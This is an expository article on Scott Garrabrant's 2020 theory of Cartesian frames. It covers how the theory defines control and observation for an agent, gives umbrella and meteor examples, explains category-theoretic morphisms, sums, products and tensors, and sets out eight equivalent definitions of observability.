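# Scott Garrabrant's Definitions of Observability in Cartesian Frames

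## October 2020: Cartesian frames and the first definition of observation

A Cartesian frame describes an agent mathematically by the options open to it and the worlds those options can lead to. In this theory, an agent can observe whether it is raining if it can make its choice depend on whether it is raining. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, introduced both ideas on 22 October 2020 in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in a sequence of twelve. MIRI later parted ways with its agent foundations team, which worked on basic theory of this kind (MIRI, 2024). Garrabrant has since joined a team of the same name at an organisation called Resolution (Gillen, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*).

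Most formal models of an agent start by giving it an input channel and an output channel. Garrabrant objected that these models treat agent and environment as primitives with a simple, stable input-output relation, and that they fix one way of dividing the world into variables, with no means of switching to another division or level of detail. The October post assumes only that an agent can choose freely between options, that these options can lead to histories of the world in various ways, and that a coarse model may count some histories as the same. Inputs, outputs and time should then follow from which choices lead to which histories. Slides for a talk three days later, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), list Marcus Hutter's model of agents, Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and game theory as the approach's three "conceptual parents".

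The theory describes only what the agent could do, not what it wants or will in fact do, and it takes "could" as given. Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence in the Alignment Newsletter, concluded that one therefore can't apply the theory directly to deterministic physical laws. It models agency from the point of view of something that already sees itself as making choices.

### The frame and its matrix

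Let W be the set of possible worlds, where each world is one complete way things could turn out. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of environments, and · maps each option a and environment e to a world a · e in W. Garrabrant calls the elements of A "possible agents" because an option can be a whole policy or way of being, not just a single movement.

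A finite frame is easiest to read as a matrix with options as rows, environments as columns and worlds as entries. In Garrabrant's running example, an agent either carries an umbrella or does not, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. The label ur denotes the world with an umbrella and rain, ns denotes the world with no umbrella and sun, and so on.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur | us |
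| never carry | nr | ns |

The image of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix. Here the image is all four worlds. Without the sun column it would be {ur, nr}, even though us and ns would still belong to W.

Two frames can look different and yet describe the same situation. Suppose the agent owns a black umbrella and a red one, and the worlds in W do not differ in umbrella colour:

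| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry the black umbrella | ur | us |
| carry the red umbrella | ur | us |
| never carry | nr | ns |

The top two rows are duplicates. Two options a₀ and a₁ count as the same if a₀ · e = a₁ · e for every e, and two environments count as the same if every option leads to the same world in both. Deleting the surplus copies leaves the frame's biextensional collapse, and two frames are biextensionally equivalent (C ≃ D) if their collapses are the same matrix up to relabelling. The frame with two umbrellas is therefore equivalent to the frame with one. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) justify this in *Cartesian Frames*, which presents part of the theory to philosophers, by saying that acts with exactly the same outcomes are one act as far as the agent is concerned. Mathematicians had long studied Cartesian frames as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant renamed them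 to mark the interpretation in terms of agency.

### What an agent can control

The counterpart of an output is an event that the agent can settle by its own choice. An event is a set S of possible worlds, such as all the worlds in which it rains. Garrabrant defined:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that a · e ∈ S for every e ∈ E}

Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that a · e ∉ S for every e ∈ E}

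Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

In matrix terms, S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S, preventable if some row lies entirely outside S, and controllable if both hold. In the two-row umbrella frame, the agent can ensure {ur, us} by always carrying the umbrella and {nr, ns} by never carrying it. It can also ensure any event that contains one of these, for a total of seven ensurable events. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are controllable.

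Controllables are facts about the world, so they include the distant effects of a movement as well as the movement itself. Garrabrant saw this as an advantage because the theory then depends less on whether we treat the motion of the mouth or the words as a speaker's output.

### What an agent can observe

For inputs Garrabrant looked at what an agent can condition on. Take an event S and two options a₀ and a₁. The options that carry out the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" form the set

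if(S, a₀, a₁) = {a ∈ A : for every e ∈ E, if a · e ∈ S then a · e = a₀ · e, and if a · e ∉ S then a · e = a₁ · e}

and the observable events are those for which the agent always has such an option:

Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : for all a₀, a₁ ∈ A, the set if(S, a₀, a₁) is nonempty}

Which branch applies depends on whether S occurs in a · e, the world that the conditional option itself brings about, not on whether S would have occurred under a₀ or a₁. This matters whenever the agent's choice affects whether S occurs.

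In the two-row frame, let S be rain, {ur, nr}, and let a₀ be "always carry" and a₁ "never carry". A conditional option would have to yield ur in the rain column and ns in the sun column. No row does, so rain is not observable. Only the empty set and W are observable in this frame. They are observable in every frame, because "if W, do a₀" is the same as a₀.

Now let the agent look out of the window first. It gains two options:

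| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur | us |
| never carry | nr | ns |
| carry only if it rains | ur | ns |
| carry only if it is sunny | nr | us |

Rain is now observable. The four rows include every pairing of an entry from the rain column with an entry from the sun column, so for any a₀ and a₁ some row has the rain entry of a₀ and the sun entry of a₁. The two new rows can be built as policies from the two old ones, and the old rows can equally be built from the new. For example, an agent that follows "carry only if it rains" when it rains and "carry only if it is sunny" otherwise will always carry. Garrabrant deliberately gave neither pair priority as the agent's real actions.

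The requirement to include every combination is strict. Without the last row, the agent can still take an umbrella when it rains and leave it at home when it is sunny, but rain is no longer observable, because no row matches "if it rains, never carry; otherwise, always carry." Shah called the criterion "very black-or-white" for this reason.

In a third version a meteor may strike the earth before the agent's birth, which adds a column with the single world m:

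| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur | us | m |
| never carry | nr | ns | m |
| carry only if it rains | ur | ns | m |
| carry only if it is sunny | nr | us | m |

The results for the three frames are as follows.

| Frame | Controllable events | Observable events |
|---|---|---|
| Two rows | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | ∅, W |
| Four rows | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} | ∅, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, W |
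| Four rows and a meteor | none | eight in all: ∅, the three events {m} (meteor), {us, ns} (sun) and {ur, nr} (rain), and every union of these three, up to W |

The meteor removes all control because m now appears in every row, so the agent cannot prevent an event that contains m or ensure one that does not. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which means "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella". Garrabrant considered treating ensurable events as the agent's outputs, which would avoid the awkward result that an agent whose existence is uncertain has no outputs. He chose controllables because they work better elsewhere in the theory, and because the agent regains its control on the assumption that no meteor strikes, since deleting the meteor column restores the four-row frame.

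{m} is also observable, which is stranger because the agent never exists in the world where the meteor strikes. It satisfies the definition trivially. Every option leads to m in the meteor column, so a₁ already carries out "if the meteor strikes, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁".

### Why the observables form a partition

If S and T are observable, so are "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". The complement, "not S", is observable because "if not S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" is the same policy as "if S, do a₁; otherwise, do a₀".

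Garrabrant built the required option for the union of two observable events, S and T, in two steps. Since S is observable, some option a₂ acts like a₀ in S and like a₁ elsewhere. Since T is observable, some option a₃ acts like a₀ in T and like a₂ elsewhere. In any environment, if the world resulting from a₃ is in T, a₃ acts like a₀. If that world is in S but not T, a₃ acts like a₂, which acts like a₀ in S. If it is in neither, a₃ acts like a₂, which acts like a₁ outside S. So a₃ belongs to if(S ∪ T, a₀, a₁). The result for intersections follows because S ∩ T is the complement of the union of the two complements.

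When W is finite, these closure properties mean that the smallest nonempty observable events divide W into non-overlapping cells, and every observable event is a union of cells. The two-row frame has one cell, W itself. The four-row frame has two cells, {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. The meteor frame has those two cells and {m}.

Garrabrant saw this as a departure from the usual notion of an input, which separates raw sense data from whatever else the agent might work out. Observables come with everything that follows logically from them. However, the agent always observes *whether* an event occurs, so an event implied by an observable event need not be observable itself. In the four-row frame, {ur, nr, us} follows from rain because it holds whenever it rains, but it is not observable because on a sunny day, whether it holds depends on the umbrella.

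The definition also covers only events, which are true or false. Garrabrant sketched a wider notion in which an agent distinguishes two disjoint events S and T. For any options a₀ and a₁, the agent must have an option that agrees with a₀ in every environment where the world is in S and with a₁ in every environment where it is in T. In any other environment, the option must agree with one of the two, but it can be either. Observing S is the special case in which T is the complement of S, and Garrabrant used only that case in the sequence.

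### The powerless bystander

Suppose the agent has one option and the environment decides everything, umbrella included:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watch | ur | nr | us | ns |

This bystander controls nothing but can observe all 16 subsets of W. It has only one option, so a₀ and a₁ are always the same, and that option carries out every conditional policy. Transposing the matrix gives an agent that picks the world outright. This agent controls all 14 events other than ∅ and W, but can observe only ∅ and W. It can't observe {ur}, for example, because no world satisfies the policy "if the world is ur, make it ns; otherwise, make it ur".

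Garrabrant granted that this looks backwards, since one would expect the agent that can do anything to see everything and the bystander to see nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the theory deals with the choices an agent can make, so the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. Observability in this sense is a property of the agent's whole set of options rather than an action like "turning on the Weather Channel".

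This account of the definition is consistent. An agent with nothing to decide has no use for information, and no choice it could make would reveal that it lacked any. But this makes the number of observable events a poor measure of how much an agent knows. If we build the four-row umbrella frame one row at a time, starting with "always carry", all 16 events are observable at first. Adding "never carry" cuts the number to two, adding "carry only if it rains" leaves it at two, and adding "carry only if it is sunny" raises it to four. Garrabrant noted that, in general, adding options can destroy observability, but removing environments never does.

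### Earlier accounts of what an agent knows

In Hutter's cybernetic model, an agent and an environment interact over time, with the agent sending out actions and receiving percepts. The model specifies the boundary between them, the two channels and the order of events, and the agent observes whatever arrives on its input channel. This often agrees with Garrabrant's definition. If the channel reports the weather and the agent may adopt any rule from reports to actions, its options are exactly the four rows above and rain is observable. Shah's Alignment Newsletter summary describes the same case when it compares an observable event to the input of a neural network: if choosing the network's parameters amounts to choosing any function of the input, the output can depend on the input in any way. The two definitions disagree when the choice of rules is restricted. An agent that receives the weather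 report but lacks the rule "carry only if it is sunny" has an input in Hutter's sense but observes nothing in Garrabrant's. The bystander is the reverse case, because it observes in Garrabrant's sense without needing an input channel.

Game theorists represent knowledge by information sets. A game in extensive form is given as a tree of moves together with its information sets. *Morphisms of open games* (2017) defines an information set as a nonempty group of nodes at which the same player moves and has the same actions available. The player cannot tell these nodes apart, so a strategy must choose the same action at all of them (*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, 2023). A game in normal form is only a matrix with a row for each complete strategy. Garrabrant described much of the sequence as an attempt to infer the extensive form from the normal form, by removing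 the labels and seeing what the remaining pattern implies about time and information.

Economists had already worked on a similar problem. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (1993), Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson identified a property of information sets, strategic independence, that is preserved in the reduced normal form, and they used it to define information sets there directly. In *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (1994), they described these as situations in which players can make certain decisions "as if they knew" that their opponents had chosen from a particular subset of strategies. This is very close to Garrabrant's idea. The main difference is that their players condition on a set of opponents' strategies, which corresponds to a set of columns, while Garrabrant's agent conditions on a set of worlds.

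Because the definition conditions on worlds, what an agent can observe depends on what the worlds specify. The ultimatum game, which Garrabrant uses to illustrate the two forms, shows this. One player offers the other 6 or 3 out of 12, and the other accepts or refuses. If the offer is refused, both get nothing. In the tree, the responder knows the offer because the two offers lead to different information sets. The normal form has four rows, one for each way of answering the two offers. If the worlds are just the payoffs, a refused 6 and a refused 3 are the same world, (0, 0), so no event in W amounts to "the offer was 6", and the responder cannot observe the offer. If the worlds also specify the offer and the reply, the responder can observe it.

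Garrabrant's observables resemble the standard model of knowledge in economics, which goes back to Robert Aumann's work of 1976 and which the October post does not discuss. In Aumann's model, each agent has a partition of the possible worlds, and it knows an event S at a world w if S holds throughout the cell that contains w. The agent knows at every world whether S holds exactly when S is a union of cells. When W is finite, Garrabrant's observables are also the unions of cells of a partition. However, Aumann takes the partition as given, regardless of what the agent can do, so a bystander may have any partition, including the coarsest, in which it knows only what is true in every world. Garrabrant computes the partition from the agent's options, and this always gives a bystander the finest partition.

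The two models also differ on whether an agent can know its own actions. In Aumann's model, someone carrying an umbrella can know it, as long as the partition separates {ur, us} from {nr, ns}. In the four-row frame, the agent cannot observe {ur, us} because it controls that set.

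## One week later: control and observation redefined by maps between frames

An agent cannot observe anything it controls, such as whether it carries an umbrella. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* contains a short proof of this, based on the columns of the matrix. A week later, Garrabrant (2020) proved it again in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, using new definitions of control and observation. These come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. They describe a frame by the maps into it and the smaller frames that make it up, rather than by its individual options.

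### Morphisms

A morphism lets the agent of one frame play the game of another. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g : A → B and h : F → E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a ∈ A and f ∈ F

The function g maps each option of C to an option of D, and h maps each environment of D to an environment of C. For any option of C and any environment of D, we must get the same world whether we map the option to D and combine the two there, or map the environment to C and combine them there.

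For example, one morphism from the two-row umbrella frame to the four-row frame sends "always carry" and "never carry" to the options of the same name and leaves rain and sun unchanged. Another, from the meteor frame to the four-row frame, leaves the options unchanged and doesn't use the meteor column. The four-row agent has more options than the two-row agent and faces fewer possible environments than the meteor frame's agent. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the 26 October post that introduced morphisms, Garrabrant therefore interpreted a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

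He conceded that this conflates two kinds of strength, having more options and having an environment that can interfere less. Suppose that in one frame the world is x unless the agent and the environment both cooperate to produce y, and that in another frame x is the only possible outcome. The first agent has more options and the second faces fewer possible environments, so there are morphisms in both directions, although the frames are not equivalent. Garrabrant also knew of no efficient general method for checking whether a morphism exists between two frames. He conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete, which would make an efficient method very unlikely.

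### Sums and products

The sum and the product each join two frames into one. They differ in who picks the game.

In the sum, the agent picks:

C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄), where a ⋄ (e, f) is a · e if a ∈ A, and a ⋆ f if a ∈ B

The symbol ⊔ stands for a union that keeps two sets separate even if they share elements. The agent chooses an option from either frame, and the environment must have a response for each. In Garrabrant's example, Rebecca is choosing a chess opening but could also put her plate on the board and have lunch. Rebecca the chess player and Rebecca the eater are two agents, and the Rebecca who can choose between chess and lunch is their sum.

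In the product, the environment picks:

C & D = (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄), where (a, b) ⋄ e is a · e if e ∈ E, and b ⋆ e if e ∈ F

Here the agent needs a pair of options, one for each game, because it doesn't choose which game it will play. We can also think of this as a sequence in which the environment chooses a game, the agent sees which one, and then both make their moves.

The four-row umbrella frame is a product of this kind. Take a rain frame, where it always rains and the agent chooses between ur and nr, and a sun frame, where it is always sunny and the agent chooses between us and ns. Their product has four options:

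| In the rain frame, in the sun frame | rain | sun | Name in the four-row frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry, carry | ur | us | always carry |
| leave, leave | nr | ns | never carry |
| carry, leave | ur | ns | carry only if it rains |
| leave, carry | nr | us | carry only if it is sunny |

The sum of the same two frames, by contrast, has a single column with the entries ur, nr, us and ns. Its agent picks the world outright, including the weather, which it sets by choosing between the two frames.

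### Control as a map from a bystander

Let 1_S be the frame with one option b, one environment for each world s in S, and b ⋆ s = s. Its agent decides nothing, but the environment guarantees that the world will be in S. If S is the event that the agent carries an umbrella, {ur, us}, then 1_S is a single row with the entries ur and us.

In the new definition, S is ensurable in C if there is a morphism from 1_S to C. This is equivalent to C having a row whose entries are all in S. A morphism from 1_S to C = (A, E, ·) consists of a function g from {b} to A and a function h from E to S. Since b is the only option of 1_S, g picks out one row a of C. The morphism condition requires b ⋆ h(e) = a · e for every environment e. Since b ⋆ h(e) = h(e), h(e) must equal a · e, the entry of row a in column e. Because h can take values only in S, such an h exists exactly when every entry of row a is in S.

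In the two-row umbrella frame, if S = {ur, us}, g picks "always carry" and h sends rain to ur and sun to us. If S = {ur, nr} (rain), there is no morphism, because h would have to send the sun column to us or ns, and neither is in S. An event S is preventable if there is a morphism from 1_(W∖S), the bystander with a promise that S will not happen.

For control, Garrabrant joined the two bystanders in a sum, 2_S = 1_S ⊕ 1_(W∖S). The agent of this frame chooses whether S happens and nothing else. The environment chooses one world in S and one outside it, to cover both cases. With S = {ur, us} the frame is:

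| | ur or nr | ur or ns | us or nr | us or ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make S happen | ur | ur | us | us |
| make S not happen | nr | ns | nr | ns |

S is controllable in C if there is a morphism from 2_S to C. Such a morphism maps "make S happen" to a row a₀ of C and "make S not happen" to a row a₁, and sends each environment e of C to a pair of worlds (s, t) with s in S and t outside it. The morphism condition requires s = a₀ · e and t = a₁ · e. A morphism therefore exists exactly when C has a row entirely inside S and a row entirely outside it, which is the original definition of control. In the two-row frame, the morphism sends rain to (ur, nr) and sun to (us, ns).

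These definitions are useful because morphisms compose. If there is a morphism from 1_S to C and another from C to D, composing them gives a morphism from 1_S to D. So whenever there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can, and the same argument with 2_S covers control. It follows that if C's agent can ensure something D's agent cannot, there is no morphism from C to D. In a comment on the post, Rob Bensinger tried to list every frame with a morphism to a certain two-by-two frame, and he included that frame's transpose. Garrabrant ruled the transpose out because its agent can ensure events that the original frame's agent cannot.

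### Sums, products and a deleted claim

An agent that may have to play either of two games can ensure only what it could ensure in both:

Ensure(C & D) = Ensure(C) ∩ Ensure(D)

An option of C & D is a pair of rows, and to ensure S, both rows must lie inside S because the environment may pick either game. The rain agent can ensure the 12 events that contain ur or nr, and the sun agent can ensure the 12 that contain us or ns. The four-row agent can ensure exactly the nine events on both lists.

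For sums, Ensure(C ⊕ D) = Ensure(C) ∪ Ensure(D), since the agent can enter whichever game lets it ensure S. The only exception involves the null frame, which has no options and no environments. Suppose C has one option, one environment and one world w, so its agent can ensure only the events that contain w. The null agent can ensure nothing, because it has no options. But C ⊕ null has one option and no environments, since each environment would have to pair one from C with one from null. Its option ensures every event, even the impossible one, because there is no environment in which it fails. Garrabrant thought it reasonable not to count null as a real frame.

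Controllables behave in the same way under products: Ctrl(C & D) = Ctrl(C) ∩ Ctrl(D). The post originally also claimed that Ctrl(C ⊕ D) = Ctrl(C) ∪ Ctrl(D) when neither frame is null. Ramana Kumar refuted this in a comment with two frames over W = {x, y}:

| Frame | Option | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | a | y | x |
| C | b | x | x |
| D | a | x | y |
| D | b | y | y |

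C's agent can ensure {x} with option b, but it can't prevent {x}, because neither of its rows consists only of y. D's agent can prevent {x} with its own option b, but no row of D consists only of x. {y} fails in both frames for the mirror-image reason, so neither agent controls anything. Now form the sum, whose agent may use any of the four options:

| Option in C ⊕ D | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
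|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's a | y | y | x | x |
| C's b | x | x | x | x |
| D's a | x | y | x | y |
| D's b | y | y | y | y |

The second row ensures {x} and the fourth prevents it, so the agent of the sum controls {x}.

Garrabrant agreed, deleted the claim and called the episode "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs". He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurables, and that controllables came much later. The mistake didn't affect the other results. The umbrella example shows it clearly. The rain agent can't stop the rain and the sun agent can't start it, so neither controls whether it rains. The agent of their sum does control this, by choosing which of the two to be. One direction of the claim still holds: the agent of the sum controls whatever either agent controls.

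### Observation as a split into two agents

For observation, the new definition uses a product. An event S is observable in C if there are frames C₀ and C₁ such that

C ≃ C₀ & C₁, with Image(C₀) ⊆ S and Image(C₁) ⊆ W∖S

An agent that can observe S therefore amounts to two agents. One chooses what to do given a promise that the world will be in S, and the other chooses given a promise that it will be outside S. In the four-row umbrella frame, these are the rain agent and the sun agent. The two-row frame does not split this way, because a rain agent choosing between ur and nr and a sun agent choosing between us and ns produce four combinations, and the frame has only two of them.

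The proof that this agrees with the first definition uses a lemma from 22 October: if S is observable in the original sense, every column of the frame lies either wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose some column e is mixed, with a₀ · e outside S and a₁ · e inside. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a that acts like a₀ if the resulting world is in S and like a₁ if it isn't. If a · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column can be mixed, which means the environment alone determines whether S happens. This condition is necessary for observability but not sufficient. In the two-row frame, the environment determines the weather, but the agent still can't observe it.

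Garrabrant's proof has three parts.

1. **The original definition respects equivalence.** If C ≃ D, we can translate an option of D into C and back again without changing its row. Let S be observable in C in the original sense, and let b₀ and b₁ be any two options of D. Translate them into options a₀ and a₁ of C. C has an option that acts like a₀ in S and like a₁ elsewhere, and its translation into D acts like b₀ in S and like b₁ elsewhere. So S is observable in D as well.

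2. **A product of the right kind makes S observable in the original sense.** Take two options of C₀ & C₁, (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁). The conditional policy "if S, do the first; otherwise, do the second" is simply (a₀, b₁). In every environment from C₀ the world is in S and comes from a₀. In every environment from C₁ the world is outside S and comes from b₁. With "always carry" and "never carry", this recipe gives the pair (carry, leave), or "carry only if it rains". Together with part 1, it shows that every event observable in the new sense is observable in the original one.

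3. **If S is observable in the original sense, C splits into such a product.** By the column lemma we can sort the columns of C into those inside S and those outside. Let C₀ keep all of C's options but only the columns inside S, and let C₁ keep all the options and the remaining columns. An option of C₀ & C₁ is then a pair (a₀, a₁) of options of C. To go from C to the product, send a to (a, a). To go back, send (a₀, a₁) to an option that acts like a₀ in S and like a₁ elsewhere, which exists because S is observable. The environments stay as they are. Neither translation changes any resulting world, so C ≃ C₀ & C₁. Garrabrant treated frames without any options separately, since the sorting of columns breaks down there, but the result is the same.

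The third part shows why the definition requires equivalence instead of equality. If we split the four-row frame this way, the rain agent and the sun agent each keep four options, so the product has 16 options. Most of these are duplicates, and deleting them leaves the original four rows.

The recipe also gives a test for finite frames. S is observable exactly when no column is mixed and the number of distinct rows in the part inside S, multiplied by the number in the part outside S, equals the number of distinct rows in the whole frame. For rain in the umbrella frames, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, so four rows are enough, but two or three are not.

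Observables have fewer convenient properties than controllables. Equivalent frames have the same observable events, but a morphism from C to D implies little about how their observables compare. Any frame has a morphism to the same frame with extra options, and extra options can reduce or increase the number of observable events, as in the row-by-row umbrella example. So an agent that is "at least as strong" in Garrabrant's sense can do at least as much but may observe less.

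### Why no agent observes what it controls

If the agent controls S in a frame with at least one environment e, it has one option that leads to a world in S in every environment and another that leads to a world outside S in every environment. Column e then contains both a world in S and a world outside S, so by the column lemma, S isn't observable.

The proof of 29 October starts from the split C ≃ C₀ & C₁. Suppose that the agent can ensure S. Then there is a morphism from 1_S to C, and hence to C₀ & C₁. A product always has a morphism to each of its parts, because an agent with a plan for both games has a plan for either one. Composing these gives a morphism from 1_S to C₁. If C₁ had an environment, this morphism would send the single option of 1_S to an option that leads to a world in S, since 1_S contains only worlds in S. But every world in C₁ is outside S. So C₁ has no environments,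 and it is equivalent to ⊤, the frame with one option and no environments.

In the same way, if the agent can prevent S, C₀ is equivalent to ⊤. An agent that controls S can both ensure and prevent it, so if the agent also observes S, then C ≃ ⊤ & ⊤ ≃ ⊤. Every event is both controllable and observable in ⊤, but only vacuously, because ⊤ has no possible environments.

Garrabrant described this version of the theorem as slightly stronger. It covers only one more frame, the null frame, because the October theorem left out all frames without environments and the new one leaves out only those equivalent to ⊤. The second proof explains the result better because it separates the effect of ensuring S from that of preventing it, and shows which half of the agent has nothing to do in each case.

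This also shows that if an agent can observe and ensure S but not prevent it, S is inevitable. C₁ is then equivalent to ⊤, and taking a frame's product with ⊤ changes nothing, so C ≃ C₀ and every world in C's matrix is in S. The columns lead to the same conclusion, because a row inside S puts a world from S in every column and no column is mixed. Conversely, an agent with at least one option can both ensure and observe any inevitable event. It can't fail to bring the event about, and the "otherwise" branch of its conditional policies never applies. The rain agent, for instance, can ensure and observe rain, but only because its frame contains no other weather.

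## November 2020: the eight definitions and why they agree

The split into a rain agent and a sun agent covers an event that either happens or doesn't. On 10 November 2020, in *Eight Definitions of Observability*, Garrabrant extended it to questions with any finite number of answers, such as whether the day is rainy, sunny or snowy. A partition V = {S₁, …, Sₙ} of W has one part for each answer. Assuming W is nonempty, the post gives eight definitions of what it means for an agent to observe V and proves them equivalent. Garrabrant thought infinite partitions probably had a nice theory too, but left it aside.

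Below, C = (A, E, ·) is a frame over W, and the function v sends each world to the part of V that contains it. Rain is the event {ur, nr} and Sun is the event {us, ns}.

### Restating the October definitions

The *definition from subsets* reduces a partition to its parts. C's agent can observe V if

Sᵢ ∈ Obs(C) for every part Sᵢ of V

so observing the weather means observing rain, observing sun and observing snow. For any event S other than ∅ and W, observing S is the same as observing the partition {S, W∖S}, because the complement of an observable event is observable.

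The *conditional policies definition* asks for a single option that handles every answer. C's agent can observe V if

for every function f : V → A there is an option a_f ∈ A such that f(v(a_f · e)) · e = a_f · e for every e ∈ E

The function f assigns one option to each answer, and a_f is a single option that does what f assigns, whichever answer holds. As in October, the relevant answer is the one that holds in the world a_f itself brings about. In the four-row umbrella frame with the partition {Rain, Sun}, there are 4² = 16 such functions, and each row serves as a_f for four of them.

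The *additive definition* restates the product split of 29 October. C's agent can observe V if

there are frames C₁, …, Cₙ over W with Image(Cᵢ) ⊆ Sᵢ and C ≃ C₁ & … & Cₙ

The agent then amounts to n agents, each with a promise that its own answer is the true one.

This definition doesn't specify how to find the smaller frames. Its constructive form, the *assuming definition*, builds them from C. To assume S is to delete every environment except those that lead to S whatever the agent does:

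Assume_S(C) = (A, E_S, ·), where E_S = {e ∈ E : a · e ∈ S for every a ∈ A}

C's agent can observe V if

C ≃ Assume_S₁(C) & … & Assume_Sₙ(C)

In other words, if we cut the matrix into one piece per answer and let the environment pick the piece, we get the original frame back.

### A team with one member for each answer

In a product only one of the agents gets to play. The two multiplicative definitions use the tensor, which describes agents acting together as a team. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆),

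C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D\*), ⋄), where (a, b) ⋄ (g, h) = a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a)

Here D\* is D with its matrix transposed, and hom(C, D\*) is the set of morphisms (g, h) from C to D\*, where g maps A to F and h maps B to E. An option for the team is a pair of options, one for each member. Because each member used to be part of the other's environment, a team environment uses h to turn each option of D's agent into an environment for C's agent, and g to turn each option of C's agent into an environment for D's agent. For every pair of options, both frames must give the same world.

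Garrabrant's example is a vote by Jack, Kate and Luke on whether to have a party, where each world is specified by who voted in favour. Jack's and Kate's frames each have two options and four environments, one for each way the other two people can vote. There are 16 functions g and 16 functions h, but only two of the 256 pairs are morphisms. These correspond to Luke voting for or against the party, so the environment of the team of Jack and Kate consists only of Luke's vote.

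We can't make a team out of the rain agent and the sun agent as they stand. One has a promise of rain and the other a promise of sun, no world satisfies both, and their tensor has no environments. Garrabrant proved more generally that C ⊗ D ≃ ⊤ whenever C's agent can ensure an event that D's agent can prevent. The members of the team therefore need frames that include every kind of weather but give each member influence in only one kind. C's agent is powerless outside S if

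for every e ∈ E and all a₀, a₁ ∈ A, if a₀ · e ∉ S then a₀ · e = a₁ · e

By the *multiplicative definition*, C's agent can observe V if

C ≃ C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ, where the agent of each Cᵢ is powerless outside Sᵢ

The agent then amounts to a team with one member per answer, each able to make a difference only where its own answer holds. The *constructive multiplicative definition* specifies the members:

C ≃ C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ, where Cᵢ = Assume_Sᵢ(C) & 1_Tᵢ and Tᵢ = (W∖Sᵢ) ∩ Image(C)

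Each member gets the piece of the matrix for its own answer, plus one constant column for every other world in the image. Garrabrant called this picture updateless. The additive picture, which he called updateful, leaves out the other worlds.

For the four-row umbrella frame, the recipe gives these two members once we delete duplicate rows:

| Rain member | rain | us | ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry in rain | ur | us | ns |
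| leave in rain | nr | us | ns |

| Sun member | sun | ur | nr |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry in sun | us | ur | nr |
| leave in sun | ns | ur | nr |

An environment for the team consists of a function g from the rain member's two options to the sun member's three columns, and a function h from the sun member's two options to the rain member's three columns. Of the 81 pairs, only two are morphisms:

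| Team's environment | g(carry in rain) | g(leave in rain) | h(carry in sun) | h(leave in sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | ur | nr | rain | rain |
| It is sunny | sun | sun | us | ns |

There are no other morphisms. Suppose that g sends "carry in rain" to the column ur. The world is then ur whatever the sun member does. In the rain member's matrix, ur appears only in the rain column, so h must send both of the sun member's options to rain. "Leave in rain" then yields nr, so g must send it to the column nr, which gives the first morphism. If g sends "carry in rain" to sun instead, the same reasoning gives the second. It can't send "carry in rain" to nr, because the world is never nr when the rain member carries.

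When it rains, the rain member decides between ur and nr, and the sun member's choice has no effect. When it is sunny, the roles reverse. The team has four options and two environments, and its matrix is the four-row frame.

### Giving the agent the weather and taking it back

The last two definitions move control over the answer across the boundary between agent and environment. Internalizing V gives this control to the agent. Put two environments e and e′ in the same group if v(a · e) = v(a · e′) for every option a, let H be the set of groups, and let E/H be the set of functions q that pick one environment from each group. Then

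Internal_V(C) = (H × A, E/H, ⋆), where (x, a) ⋆ q = a · q(x)

The agent now picks the group as well as its option, and the environment needs a response ready in every group.

Externalizing V does the same with the roles exchanged. Put two options a and a′ in the same group if v(a · e) = v(a′ · e) for every environment e, let G be the set of groups, and let A/G be the set of functions q that pick one option from each group. Then

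External_V(C) = (A/G, G × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (x, e) = q(x) · e

Now the environment picks the group, and the agent needs an option ready in every group. Shah's example in the Alignment Newsletter is Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out and then chooses a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalize the first decision, the remaining agent has both a recipe and a restaurant in mind and waits to hear which it needs.

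By the *internalizing-externalizing definition*, C's agent can observe V if

A = ∅, or C ≃ External_V(Internal_V(D)) for some frame D over W

which means that C could have arisen by giving some agent control of the answer and then taking it away. The *constructive* form uses C itself. C's agent can observe V if

A = ∅, or C ≃ External_V(Internal_V(C))

so the round trip must leave C as it was. Both definitions make an exception for an agent without options, because an externalized frame always has at least one.

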